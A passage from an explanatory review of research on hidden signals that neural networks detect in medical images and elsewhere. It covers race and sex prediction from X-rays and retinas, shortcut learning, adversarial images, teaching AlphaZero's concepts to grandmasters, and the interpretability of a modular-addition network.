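Attempts to locate the information in the image also failed. One filter removed fine detail and kept broad shapes, and another did the reverse. Networks trained on either kind of filtered image did well, even when so little structure remained that the radiologists on the team could not tell the image was an X-ray. At a resolution of 160 by 160 pixels, the AUC was still above 0.95, and at 4 by 4 it was better than chance.

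The team also divided each X-ray into nine squares. Removing any one square made little difference, and in most cases a single square was almost as good as the whole image. Networks did best with the whole image, worse with the lungs removed, and worst with the lungs alone. Covering the areas that seemed most important to the network's answer reduced the AUC, but never below 0.67.

So the information is present many times over, and at least two situations could explain this. Patients' bodies might differ slightly in many places, or something might affect the whole image at once, such as the exposure or the software that adjusts contrast. A difference in contrast would appear in all nine squares, and grain caused by low exposure would remain after broad shapes were removed. These tests cannot distinguish between the two situations.

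Gichoya and colleagues had some evidence against the imaging equipment as the cause, since networks trained on images from a single type of equipment or a single hospital also predicted race. They added that patients in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert were X-rayed in the same places and by the same procedures, "presumably independently of race", an assumption that later studies examined.

### Gray levels, machine settings and body fat

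Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, removed all the structure from 298,827 chest X-rays by keeping only the percentage of pixels at each of 255 gray levels in each image. A neural network given only these percentages predicted race with an AUC of up to 0.69, and a method that combines many decision trees reached 0.77. X-rays of Black patients had more pixels at the darker levels, which tend to show background, skin, muscle and parts of the lungs, and fewer at the levels associated with bone.

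The counts are a real clue, but they carry much less information than the full image. On images from one model of scanner, a network that used the counts had an AUC of about 0.67, and a network that used the full image had 0.99. If cues are independent and their scores follow normal distributions, it would take nearly 30 cues as good as the counts to reach 0.99. Burns and colleagues say it is unclear whether networks trained on full images use the counts at all.

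They also held the tube voltage and exposure fixed, and the full-image network still had an AUC of 0.99. The network can therefore predict race without differences in those two settings or between scanner models. But the counts may still reflect body build, and the controls did not include the direction of the X-ray beam.

Lotter studied technical settings such as the view in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Nature Communications, 2024). According to Sutariya and Petersen, in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026), these settings were major contributors to race prediction.

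The view depends partly on how ill the patient is. In a standard chest X-ray, the patient stands and the beam passes from back to front. If the patient is too ill to stand, staff often use a portable machine, and the beam passes from front to back. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* analyzed 112,104 X-rays and found that front-to-back images were more likely to be labeled with disease. The odds of consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, were more than three times as high. The view can therefore indicate how ill a patient was. If illness or access to care differs between racial groups, the view can also indicate race, even if anatomy does not differ by race.

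*RadDiff* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with an automated system. A language model describes possible differences between small samples from two groups of X-rays, and another model scores each description on the full groups. The system attributed race prediction to differences in how the images were taken, not to anatomy. On 57 pairs of groups with known differences, however, its top answer was right only 47% of the time. It can also propose only differences that can be put into words, so its finding about race prediction is better treated as a hypothesis.

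Sutariya and Petersen asked whether preparing the images differently would remove information about race. They trained networks to diagnose disease on MIMIC-CXR, froze them, and then trained a new final layer to predict race from their representations. The resulting AUCs measure how much information about race a diagnostic model incidentally retains, so they are much lower than Gichoya's and not comparable with them.

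| Preparation of the images | Race, MIMIC-CXR | Race, CheXpert | Diagnosis, MIMIC-CXR | Diagnosis, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| Masking everything but the lungs and a margin | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |
| Cropping to a box around the lungs | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| Evening out local contrast | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 |

On MIMIC-CXR, none of the methods made much difference to race prediction. On CheXpert, which the diagnostic networks had not seen in training, masking and cropping reduced it, and cropping did so with almost no loss of diagnostic performance. Some of the information therefore lies outside the lungs, but the information inside them was enough to predict race about as well on MIMIC-CXR. Evening out the contrast changes the gray levels considerably but had no effect, which is a weak sign that these networks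 do not encode race mainly through gray-level counts. The effect of cropping is small, and these results do not show whether it would hold at other hospitals.

Sometimes the location of the signal is much clearer. Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025), in *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, used heart MRI scans of 218 Black and 218 White volunteers, matched for age and sex and all scanned on the same machine. A network identified race with 95.9% accuracy from the full images and 91.3% when the team blurred the heart. When they cropped the images tightly around the heart, accuracy fell to 55.4%, close to guessing.

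Lee and colleagues had chosen these tests after mapping which areas of the image most affected the network's answers. The area with the strongest effect was an imaging artifact in 50% of test images, a part of the body outside the heart, such as the fat under the skin, in 42%, and the heart in 6%. One known type of artifact is a ghost, a faint echo of the skin and fat that repeats across the picture. The scanner produces the ghost, but its shape depends on the patient's body, so it can carry real information about it. The Black volunteers had a higher average body-mass index, 28.6 against 26.9, which may account for some of the difference.

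### What the tests settle about race

In some kinds of scan, researchers have traced part of the signal to the view, gray levels and tissue outside the organ of interest. Nobody has shown that the known causes are enough to produce an AUC of 0.97 or more on chest X-rays, so we don't know how much of the signal comes from patients' bodies and how much from the way hospitals image them.

Agreement between methods can show that a signal is real, but not whether it comes from patients' bodies or from how hospitals take the images. Networks of several designs predict race from X-rays, even at hospitals that supplied no training data. *An Investigation into Race Bias in Random Forest Models* reports that even hand-designed measurements of breast MRI scans contain information about race. The signal is therefore not noise, nor is it peculiar to one network or hospital. But the hospitals may share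 habits. If Black patients were more likely to get a portable X-ray at all of them, a network that learned this pattern at one would also predict race at the others. The heart scans are better evidence that differences between bodies matter, because one scanner produced them all, but those networks relied on features that a chest X-ray may not show.

An intervention cannot settle the central question, because nobody can change a patient's race and repeat the scan. But staff could image the same patient with two different views or settings and see whether the predicted race changes. A change would mean that the view or settings contribute to the prediction, but a stable prediction would not show which part of the body was responsible.

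Part of the difficulty is that the target in these studies is self-reported race, which can be connected to an X-ray through body build, illness, medical care or equipment. An anatomist would consider a cue that comes from unequal use of portable machines an artifact, but someone studying inequality in hospitals would consider it signal.

### Whether diagnostic models use race as a shortcut

Whether a diagnostic model relies on race matters more to patients than where it gets the information about race. Race can serve as a shortcut because diseases are not equally common in every group. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) used MIMIC-CXR images in which 27% of X-rays of White patients showed pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), compared with 16% of those of Black patients. A network that can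 detect race could lower its average error by giving Black patients lower scores for effusion, but it would then miss more of the Black patients who have it.

Gichoya and colleagues found that they could predict race from the representations of a disease model, and took this as a sign of risk. Glocker and colleagues object that a representation can contain information that doesn't affect the model's answer. Suppose a network computes two numbers, a and b, and diagnoses disease from their sum. If race affects only their difference, a new final layer can predict race from a − b, but changing a patient's race would not change the diagnosis. The model is not using race, even though both predictions depend on the same two numbers. It would be using race if the diagnosis also depended on a − b.

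The mammogram study supports this objection. It took three networks that estimate breast density and adapted them to predict race, with AUCs between 0.79 and 0.83. The results were about the same whether or not the original network's training data included racial variation. A network trained without that variation could not have learned race as a shortcut, so recovering race from a network afterwards is poor evidence that the network uses it.

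Differences in error rates are more direct evidence, though they have several possible causes. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) compared 117 chest X-ray models. On MIMIC-CXR, none had a significant difference in AUC between racial groups, but 107 had a significant difference in the false-positive rate, the share of patients without a disease whom the model flags as having it. Both can be true because raising every score in one group by the same amount doesn't change the ranking within that group, so its AUC stays the same. But more patients without the disease then score above a threshold shared by all groups.

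A race shortcut could shift the scores this way, but so could differences in age or view. When the researchers compared groups within the same hospital, view and age band, 88 of the 117 models still had a significant difference in false positives. Glocker and colleagues removed part of the gap in their own models by resampling the test patients so that the groups had similar ages and rates of disease. The remaining differences are consistent with a shortcut but do not prove one.

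The natural way to test whether a model's diagnosis depends on race is to change whatever indicates race in the image, leave the signs of disease alone, and see whether the diagnosis changes. Researchers cannot do this cleanly yet because they do not know what in the image indicates race.

### Beer, refried beans and knees

In a 2024 study in Scientific Reports, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, a task that should have been impossible. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes the experiment, which used X-rays from a large American study of arthritis. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports AUCs of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

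Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* quotes the researchers' conclusion that the networks had found no "hidden truth about beans or beer", but that the results were not "mere chance" either. According to ZME Science, networks could also identify the patient's sex from the X-rays with 98.7% accuracy, the clinic with 98.2% and the patient's race with 92.1%. They could also tell the manufacturer of the machine and the year of the X-ray. Clinics place their labels differently and black out different areas to hide patients' details, so these marks can reveal the clinic.

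Any of these facts could be linked to diet. If half the patients are women, and 50% of the women and 25% of the men avoid beer, women make up two-thirds of those who avoid it and 40% of those who do not. A network that recognized only sex and scored all women above all men would have an AUC of (1 + 0.67 − 0.40)/2 ≈ 0.63. Knees differ between the sexes, so the network would be using a real feature of the body as a shortcut, whereas a shortcut based on the position of a label would be an artifact.

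Tracing the origin gives only a partial answer here. Hill's team tried to remove differences between clinics and machines but had little success, because the networks then used other patterns that they had not used before. The researchers also caution that a network's ability to learn a cue does not prove it uses that cue for another task. They have identified possible cues but have no measure of how much each one contributed.

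Agreement between methods could be misleading. A second network trained on the same X-rays would probably also learn to identify the clinics and reach a similar AUC. Testing on X-rays from clinics outside the study would be a better check, but it would not expose a network that relied on sex if men and women at those clinics also differed in their drinking.

In principle, an intervention would settle the question. Patients could give up refried beans for a year and have their knees X-rayed again on the same machine. The experiment is unnecessary because it is so implausible that beans leave a mark on the knee. That verdict comes from background knowledge, not from any of the three tests.

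Background knowledge is a less reliable guide in other cases. Radiologists were confident that scans do not reveal race, and eye doctors knew of no clear difference between male and female retinas. In the knee X-rays, the same cues could also support a plausible claim. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, found that patients' medical outcomes differed significantly between the clinics in the arthritis study. A network could therefore predict an outcome partly by recognizing the clinic, and its AUC would look like evidence of a medical discovery.

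## Whether people can learn to see what a model has found

People may not be able to use a pattern even when it is real. If they can use it after some instruction, they had just not noticed it, but if no practical amount of instruction would help, they are unable to learn it. One can test this by teaching people and then measuring their performance on new cases. Success shows that people can use whatever they learned, but failure is harder to interpret because the teaching may have been poor or too short.

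The size of a success matters as well. Suppose two labels are equally common and an observer names the right one with probability p, erring equally often in each direction. The observer's answers then carry 1 − H(p) bits of information about the label, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This gives 0.005 bits at 54% correct, 0.075 bits at 66% and 0.34 bits at 83%. With enough trials, an experiment can establish that people who are right 54% of the time are doing better than chance, but their answers contain about one-seventieth as much information as those of a network that is right 83% of the time.

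### How adversarial images affect people

Adversarial perturbations, the small changes that make a network misclassify an image, normally seem to have no effect on people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested this on 38 volunteers in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). They designed each perturbation to fool ten image networks at once, since a perturbation that fools several networks is more likely to fool another. They also placed a layer in front of each network to blur the picture away from its center, as the eye does. This kept the perturbations from relying on detail that viewers could not see.

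Participants saw a picture for about 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random high-contrast patterns, and pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". People make mistakes even on normal pictures when they see them so briefly, so small effects become measurable. Brief viewing also makes human vision more like these networks, in which signals travel in one direction only, because later stages of the visual system have little time to send signals back to earlier ones.

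In the main condition, the perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 of 255 brightness levels. People could notice them, but with unlimited time they would still have recognized the animal. To check whether the perturbations merely made pictures harder to see, Elsayed and colleagues also showed pictures with the perturbation turned upside down. In another condition, with slightly larger perturbations of up to 40 levels, both answer choices were wrong. For example, participants saw a picture of an airplane perturbed towards "dog" and had to choose between "cat" and "dog". Poor picture quality could not explain a tendency to choose "dog".

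Elsayed and colleagues concluded that perturbations that transfer between networks also influence people's choices under time pressure. Many of the same researchers removed the time limit in a later study, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023). They showed people two versions of a picture and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat, including when neither contained one. People chose the version perturbed towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than two levels. The team attributed this mainly to statistical properties of natural images that affect both people and networks.

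In other experiments, people tried to guess a network's answer. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) reports eight experiments on five sets of adversarial images, some of which look like meaningless patterns. Participants picked the network's label over other labels more often than they would have by chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition may be a surprisingly good guide to how machines misclassify images.

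*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes this conclusion. It reports that people and networks agreed only weakly, and that agreement varied greatly across participants and images. What agreement there was seemed to come from educated guesses, which the short list of possible answers made easier. Suppose a pattern of yellow and black stripes makes a network answer "school bus". Someone choosing between "school bus" and "strawberry" can pick the network's answer from color alone, but may fail if the other option is "bumblebee". When the researchers controlled for such factors in five further experiments, agreement fell almost to chance. Agreement was rare even on images to which several networks had confidently given the same label.

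This objection is strong against the claim that people can decipher what networks detect. It is weaker against the experiments by Elsayed and Veerabadran, whose participants judged pictures that differed in the direction of a perturbation, not in any obvious color or shape. Their results suggest that human vision registers some of the signals that networks use. But participants showed only a slight bias in forced choices, far short of a network's accuracy. The experiments also measured untrained reactions, so they don't show how much practice would help.

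### Looking for visible signs of sex in the retina

The retina is a better test because researchers have tried to find out what the networks use and then teach it to people. Poplin and colleagues first mapped which parts of a photograph most affected their networks' predictions. Ophthalmologists reviewed the maps for 100 photographs without knowing which prediction each map belonged to. The maps for sex mainly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. But the team made the maps with smaller, weaker networks than the ones that reached an AUC of 0.97, so the maps may not show what the best networks used.

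Eye doctors proposed many explanations for how a network could tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, including the thickness of the tissue behind it. In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) tested some of these ideas with their own network, which was right 82.9% of the time. One idea was that women's retinas might have a patchy pattern of light-sensitive cells that men's lack, because most women have two X chromosomes but each cell uses only one. Women with Turner syndrome have a single X chromosome, so their retinas should not have this pattern. The network still classified 33 of 36 photographs of people with the syndrome as female, so Dieck and colleagues rejected the idea.

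They also covered parts of 120 photographs with gray squares to see when the network's answer changed. Covering the area around the optic disc had a strong effect in 80% of the photographs, and covering the center of the macula, the region around the fovea, did so in about half. They marked the disc and fovea by hand in 15,000 photographs, but the size and position of these marks hardly separated men from women. They noticed a difference in the angles between blood vessels near the disc only after looking through hundreds of photographs that the network had classified correctly and with a high score.

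Another team had already arrived at vessel angles from what anatomists knew about the shape of the eye. That team also found differences in color. Dieck and colleagues did not, they think because they had evened out the color of their photographs before training. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2026) combined 42 measurements of angles, shape and color from 1,653 healthy eyes of people aged 40 or older. Together, the measurements predicted sex with an AUC of 0.80. In the group's earlier studies, similar measurements gave 0.78 for adults in their twenties but only 0.63 for children with an average age of 8.5. On average, women had more oval optic discs, vessels closer to the fovea and a greener color around the disc. Yamashita and colleagues accept that their measurements may miss some of the differences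 that networks use.

Delavari and colleagues took their hypotheses from a network they had trained on 3,306 photographs. They altered photographs so that the network would score them as more male or more female. The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc. From these pictures the team listed 14 specific differences that might exist between real male and female eyes, such as a larger disc or more branching vessels in men. They tested all 14 on 100 new photographs, found nine significant differences, and tested those nine on another 400 photographs, where five replicated. The table gives the size of each difference in standard deviations.

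| Difference in men's eyes | First test, 100 photographs | Second test, 400 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| More vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 |
| More points where vessels meet or end | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Greater total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| More of the upper quarter on the temple side covered by vessels | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| Darker area around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 |

Every difference was smaller in the second test. This is expected when researchers keep only the significant results of a small test, because differences exaggerated by chance are more likely to be significant. A larger optic disc in men looked like a clear sign in the first test, where the difference was 0.71 standard deviations, but in the second test the difference shrank to 0.12 and was no longer significant.

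### Training people to tell male from female retinas

Delavari and colleagues then tested 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. On each trial, participants saw one male and one female retina side by side and chose the male one. Before training, the ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time and the others 52.0%, neither significantly different from chance. The training took about 15 minutes and consisted of a short presentation on the new signs followed by 50 practice pairs with feedback. Afterwards, the ophthalmologists scored 65.9% and the others 66.2% on 100 pairs without feedback.

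Years of examining retinas thus gave the ophthalmologists no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with a study of chick sexing, a job that people thought required long experience. Researchers found a simple feature that distinguishes male from female chicks and explained it to novices, who quickly did as well as professionals. Finding the feature may have been harder than learning to apply it.

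The online quiz that Dieck and colleagues ran was less successful. Participants were told about the difference in vessel angles, practised on 50 photographs with feedback, and were then tested on 50 more. The 210 participants were right 54% of the time on average, significantly better than chance but far below the network's 82.9%. The best scored around 70%, but this is weak evidence of special skill. If everyone had a true success rate of 54%, scores on 50 photographs would still vary by luck, with a standard deviation of about seven percentage points, and the best of 210 people would be expected to score a little over 70%.

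The two results are not directly comparable, because choosing between a male and a female retina is easier than classifying one retina alone. If viewers' impressions of male and female eyes are normally distributed with equal spread, 66% on pairs corresponds to about 61% on single photographs. Delavari's participants therefore did better than the quiz-takers, perhaps because they learned several signs instead of relying mainly on one.

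The share of pairs that a person gets right is, by definition, that person's AUC. The trained participants therefore had an AUC of about 0.66, which can be compared with the networks' scores. Two more studies help with this comparison. Berk, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from small data*, trained networks on only about 2,500 photographs. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, used a large but mixed collection from hospital patients.

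| Who or what made the prediction | Retinal photographs used | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Network, Poplin and colleagues | 1,779,020 | 0.97 |
| Network, Korot and colleagues | 173,819 | 0.93 |
| Network, Munk and colleagues | 135,667, including those for testing | 0.80 |
| 42 measurements, Yamashita and colleagues | 1,653 | 0.80 |
| Network, Delavari and colleagues | 3,306 | 0.66 and 0.73 on two test sets |
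| Networks, Berk and colleagues | about 2,500 | up to 0.72 |
| People, Delavari and colleagues | 100, plus a short presentation | 0.66 |

The studies used different patients, so small differences between rows mean little. But people trained on 100 photographs performed nearly as well as networks trained on a few thousand. The best networks did better, perhaps partly because the people had practiced so little. Korot and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that people cannot match a network's ability to combine patterns from billions of tiny variations in pixels. We can't tell from the two training studies whether this is true, because both gave people only a brief lesson.

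It is also unclear exactly what the participants learned. If the five signs were independent, the differences in the larger test would together give an AUC of about 0.65. The real figure is probably lower, because an eye with more vessel branches will usually also have more meeting points and greater total length. Participants scored at least this well, perhaps by chance or perhaps because the practice pairs taught them something that was not in the presentation.

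The study also does not show that the network relied on these five signs. The altered photographs helped the team find these differences between real eyes, but the team did not remove them from photographs to see whether the network's accuracy fell. The signs may change with disease. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, trained networks on eyes that diabetes had damaged and reached AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75. Their maps highlighted the macula in women and the optic disc and outer vessels in men, whereas in healthy eyes the maps had highlighted similar areas in both sexes. The team points out that such maps show where the important information lies but not what it is.

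People could use part of the retina's pattern after 15 minutes of teaching, so that part was visible to them and had only gone unnoticed. The rest might be signs that nobody has described yet, or many faint cues that people cannot add up by eye.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, and became far stronger than any person. It combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero that chess players did not already have, and to teach them to four top grandmasters.

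They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning something concise that helps with a task and can be passed on to someone else. They assume that each concept c corresponds to a direction in the network's representation at some layer. To find that direction, they look for the vector v that solves

minimize ‖v‖₁, subject to the constraints that define the concept

where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Minimizing this sum pushes most entries to zero, so the vector keeps only what the concept needs. For a static concept, such as one side having a certain piece, the constraints require v to score positions with the concept above positions without it. For a dynamic concept, which involves a plan over several moves, they compare positions along the continuation AlphaZero chose with positions along worse continuations that its search also considered.

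This method produces many candidates, including ideas that players already know, so Schut and colleagues filtered them for novelty and teachability. To check novelty, they compared the internal representations of positions from AlphaZero's games with those from human games, and kept vectors containing information that appeared only in the representations from AlphaZero's games. The human games covered a wider range of positions, so greater variety in AlphaZero's games did not explain the difference. To check teachability, they tested whether a concept could help another AI system that lacked it solve a relevant task.

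Schut and colleagues turned the surviving concepts into chess puzzles. In one position, most players would capture on the right-hand side of the board with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first rank to regroup its pieces on the other side. The researchers describe this as the only plan that keeps the advantage. The grandmasters first tried to solve puzzles on their own, then studied AlphaZero's moves in examples of the same concept, and then tried again.

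All four found more of AlphaZero's moves after studying the examples, and their comments suggested they understood the plans. Many of the concepts combined familiar ideas in ways that break traditional principles of play. Schut and colleagues suspect that people learn early which ideas belong in which kinds of position, while AlphaZero never acquired such habits.

The study had only four students. If each had been equally likely to improve or get worse for reasons unrelated to the concepts, all four would have improved one time in 16. Comparing the same players before and after also cannot show whether they learned a concept, got used to the puzzles, or learned that AlphaZero often makes surprising moves.

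Because Schut and colleagues discarded concepts that another AI system could not learn, their study also provides little evidence about how many of AlphaZero's ideas people cannot learn. Their method would miss ideas that the network does not represent as a single direction. The novelty check used human games as AlphaZero's network represents them and did not test what grandmasters know, so a player may already have understood an idea that rarely appears in recorded games. Still, the study gives some evidence that at least part of AlphaZero's unusual play was unfamiliar to experts but learnable from examples.

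The grandmasters learned without anyone putting the concepts into words. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that language models could teach such concepts through conversation. A chess system that could talk would work out what a player already understands, set puzzles just beyond that level and answer questions. Kim and colleagues do not test this proposal, and they warn that it depends on a cooperative model and that results would be hard to evaluate because every student would have a different conversation.

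### A network that adds by turning angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) recovered nearly the whole method that a small network had learned in training. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which is like adding on a clock with hours numbered 0 to 112, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training. The network first memorized these and only much later gave correct answers for the others.

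The method it had learned treats numbers as angles. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The network represents an input a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b in the same way. It then combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score equal to

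cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This score reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b or differs from it by a multiple of 113. The network needs no separate step to subtract 113, because a full turn brings an angle back to where it started.

An ordinary 12-hour clock makes the arithmetic easy to follow. To add 9 and 5, let each hour be 30 degrees, so that 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. Their cosines are 0 and −0.866, and their sines are −1 and 0.5. The identities give

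cos(sum) = 0 × (−0.866) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(sum) = (−1) × (−0.866) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.866

The angle with this cosine and sine is 60°, or 2 o'clock, which is the right answer. The score for c = 2 is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.866 × 0.866 = 1. For 1 and 3 o'clock it is 0.866, and for 8 o'clock, directly opposite, it is −1.

With 113 hours and k = 1, neighboring answers would be hard to tell apart, because an answer that is wrong by one would score 0.998 and the right one would score 1. The network avoids this problem by adding the scores for several values of k. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely, the values were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The right answer scores 1 for each, or 5 in total if all five have equal weight. An answer that is wrong by one scores 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, for a total of about −1.97.

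Nanda and colleagues worked this out from the network's weights and activations. They started with the table that gives the network's first representation of each input number, and used a Fourier transform to break its columns down into waves of different frequencies. A few frequencies accounted for almost everything in the table, although training could have produced any mixture. They then found that most units in the next layer computed products of cosines and sines at a single one of those frequencies, as the identities require. The weights leading to the output turned these products into the scores above.

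The formula accounted for about 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. The researchers also tested the explanation by removing frequencies from the network. Removing one of the key frequencies made the network much worse, whereas removing frequencies other than the key ones did no harm. The evidence for this method is therefore much better than the evidence for the five retinal signs, because nobody has shown that the network depends on those signs.

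Mathematicians have known these identities for centuries, but the network's weights look like meaningless numbers at first sight, and people had no reason to suspect that a network would add this way. The researchers could recover the method partly because the task is tiny. They could run every possible input, knew the right answers, and had a mathematical tool that suited the method. For a network that classifies retinas, researchers have none of these advantages except labels for some of the photographs.

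### Teaching as a test of understanding

In 1988 the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed a standard for machine learning that depends on what people gain from it. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, describe its three levels. A weak system gets better at a task as it sees more data. A strong system also expresses what it has learned in symbols that people can read. An ultra-strong system goes further and teaches people, so that they perform better on new cases than they would have by studying the data themselves. Ai and colleagues measure this as

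E = τ_ex − τ_h

where τ_ex is the average score of people who studied the machine's explanation, and τ_h is the average score of a similar group who studied only examples. A value of E reliably above zero is needed to meet the standard.

This test is demanding because it requires a comparison group. Delavari's participants improved by 14 percentage points, but they both received descriptions of the new signs and practiced on 50 pairs with feedback. Calculating E would have required another group who practiced on the same pairs without the descriptions. The chess study would likewise need grandmasters who solved the same number of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's moves. Both studies show that people can learn something, but neither isolates what the machine's discovery contributed.

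The addition network fits Michie's criterion badly for another reason. Someone who knows its method can calculate its scores but will not get better at adding, because the method is much slower by hand than ordinary arithmetic. The criterion measures whether people have gained a useful skill from a machine. Someone could gain such a skill without knowing how the model works, or understand the model completely and still not gain one.

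Earlier systems have met the criterion in a few small domains, including a simple game and the rediscovery of merge sort, a method for putting lists in order. In the game and sorting studies, experts wrote templates by hand to turn the machine's rules into explanations. Ai and colleagues tested whether language models could do this instead. They had a program learn explicit logical rules for finding a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible.

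The best first test splits the possible faults as evenly as possible. With eight equally likely faults, a four-four split gives one bit of information, a two-six split gives 0.81 bits, and a one-seven split gives 0.54. Two language models specialized for code described the learned rules, and DeepSeek R1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned those descriptions into explanations for ordinary readers. Three language models graded the explanations, and the researchers checked the highest-rated quarter for errors before choosing which to use.

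They recruited 150 people and analyzed the results of 144. Of these, 40 learned only from examples with feedback, 62 also received explanations written by the language models, and 42 received short explanations written by experts. Both groups with explanations also saw highlights in the feedback. Everyone then chose tests in 15 new problems about circuits, blocked water pipes and searching an ordered list, all of which reward the same strategy.

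The three groups did not differ significantly in any of the domains, but the explanations may still have helped. With 40 people in one group and 62 in the other, a direct comparison would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.57 standard deviations, so the trial could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

Ai and colleagues then separately analysed the 56 people who had done well on their first problem. In this group, people who read the expert explanations scored 1.08 standard deviations higher on circuits than people who learned only from examples, while those who read the model-written explanations did no better than the examples-only group. The benefit of expert explanations is tentative because it barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.046) and was found by dividing participants after the main analysis had shown no effect.

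The models that graded the explanations had preferred the model-written ones to the hand-written templates from earlier studies, even though those templates had successfully taught people. Ai and colleagues suspect that the model-written explanations were too long. The experts stated the central rule briefly, while the models wrote well-organized but wordy texts that may have taken more effort to follow than the task itself. Newer models may explain better, and a conversation of the kind Kim and colleagues propose might work where a fixed text did not. But the rules in this trial were already explicit, and the researchers had checked the explanations for errors. That checking would be much harder for a network that classifies retinas.

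## Whether this is a different kind of intelligence

Ophthalmologists learned some of the signs of sex in the retina within 15 minutes, and four grandmasters picked up some of AlphaZero's plans. In both cases the best machines remained far better than the students. One explanation is that such systems have a kind of intelligence of their own. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Models succeed partly by using features that people do not use.
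2. Those features do a substantial part of the work.
3. Intelligences differ in kind when they use different concepts, even if they solve the same tasks.

If all three are true, a model that relies on cues we miss differs from us in kind, and not only in skill.

In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) suggest one could argue that AI has created new modes of understanding, though they have not established this. Language models store an enormous number of correlations and use them on problems that people seem to solve with a few compact concepts. Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether it still makes sense to call the correlations "spurious" or the solutions "shortcuts" if they work well enough. On their view, statistical models would do best on problems with a great deal of recorded knowledge, and people would do best on problems with little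 data but clear causes.

### Whether people lack these features

The shifted-label experiment is good evidence that image networks use patterns people do not notice. But people may still respond to patterns they do not notice, as in the experiments with adversarial images. They can also start using other patterns as soon as someone describes them, and a feature that people can learn in fifteen minutes is weak evidence of a different kind of intelligence. Stronger evidence would require features that people cannot use even after good teaching, and the teaching experiments so far were too short to identify any.

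In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues compared human and machine vision using pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people went by shape about 96% of the time, and ResNet-50, a standard image network, 22% of the time. The same kind of network reached 81% after training on pictures repainted in random artistic styles, which made texture a poor guide. In 2023, a much larger Google network, ViT-22B, reached 87%. The preference for texture therefore depended heavily on how engineers had trained the networks.

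By other measures, networks no longer become more like people as they become more accurate. Drew Linsley, Pinyuan Feng and Thomas Serre argued in 2025, in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, that gains in accuracy used to make networks' vision more like that of primates. On three benchmarks, they found that this similarity leveled off, and in some cases fell, as networks reached or passed human accuracy. They suggest that the newer networks may use visual strategies that primates do not.

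Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues reported a more specific difference in Nature in 2025. People organize what they know in levels, from fine distinctions to broad ones, and vision models do not capture all of these levels. The team trained one model to imitate people's judgments of similarity and used it to adjust others. The adjusted models agreed better with people and also did better on various other tasks, including some with a distribution shift. So networks can capture more of this human structure than they do with their usual training.

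### How much work the features do

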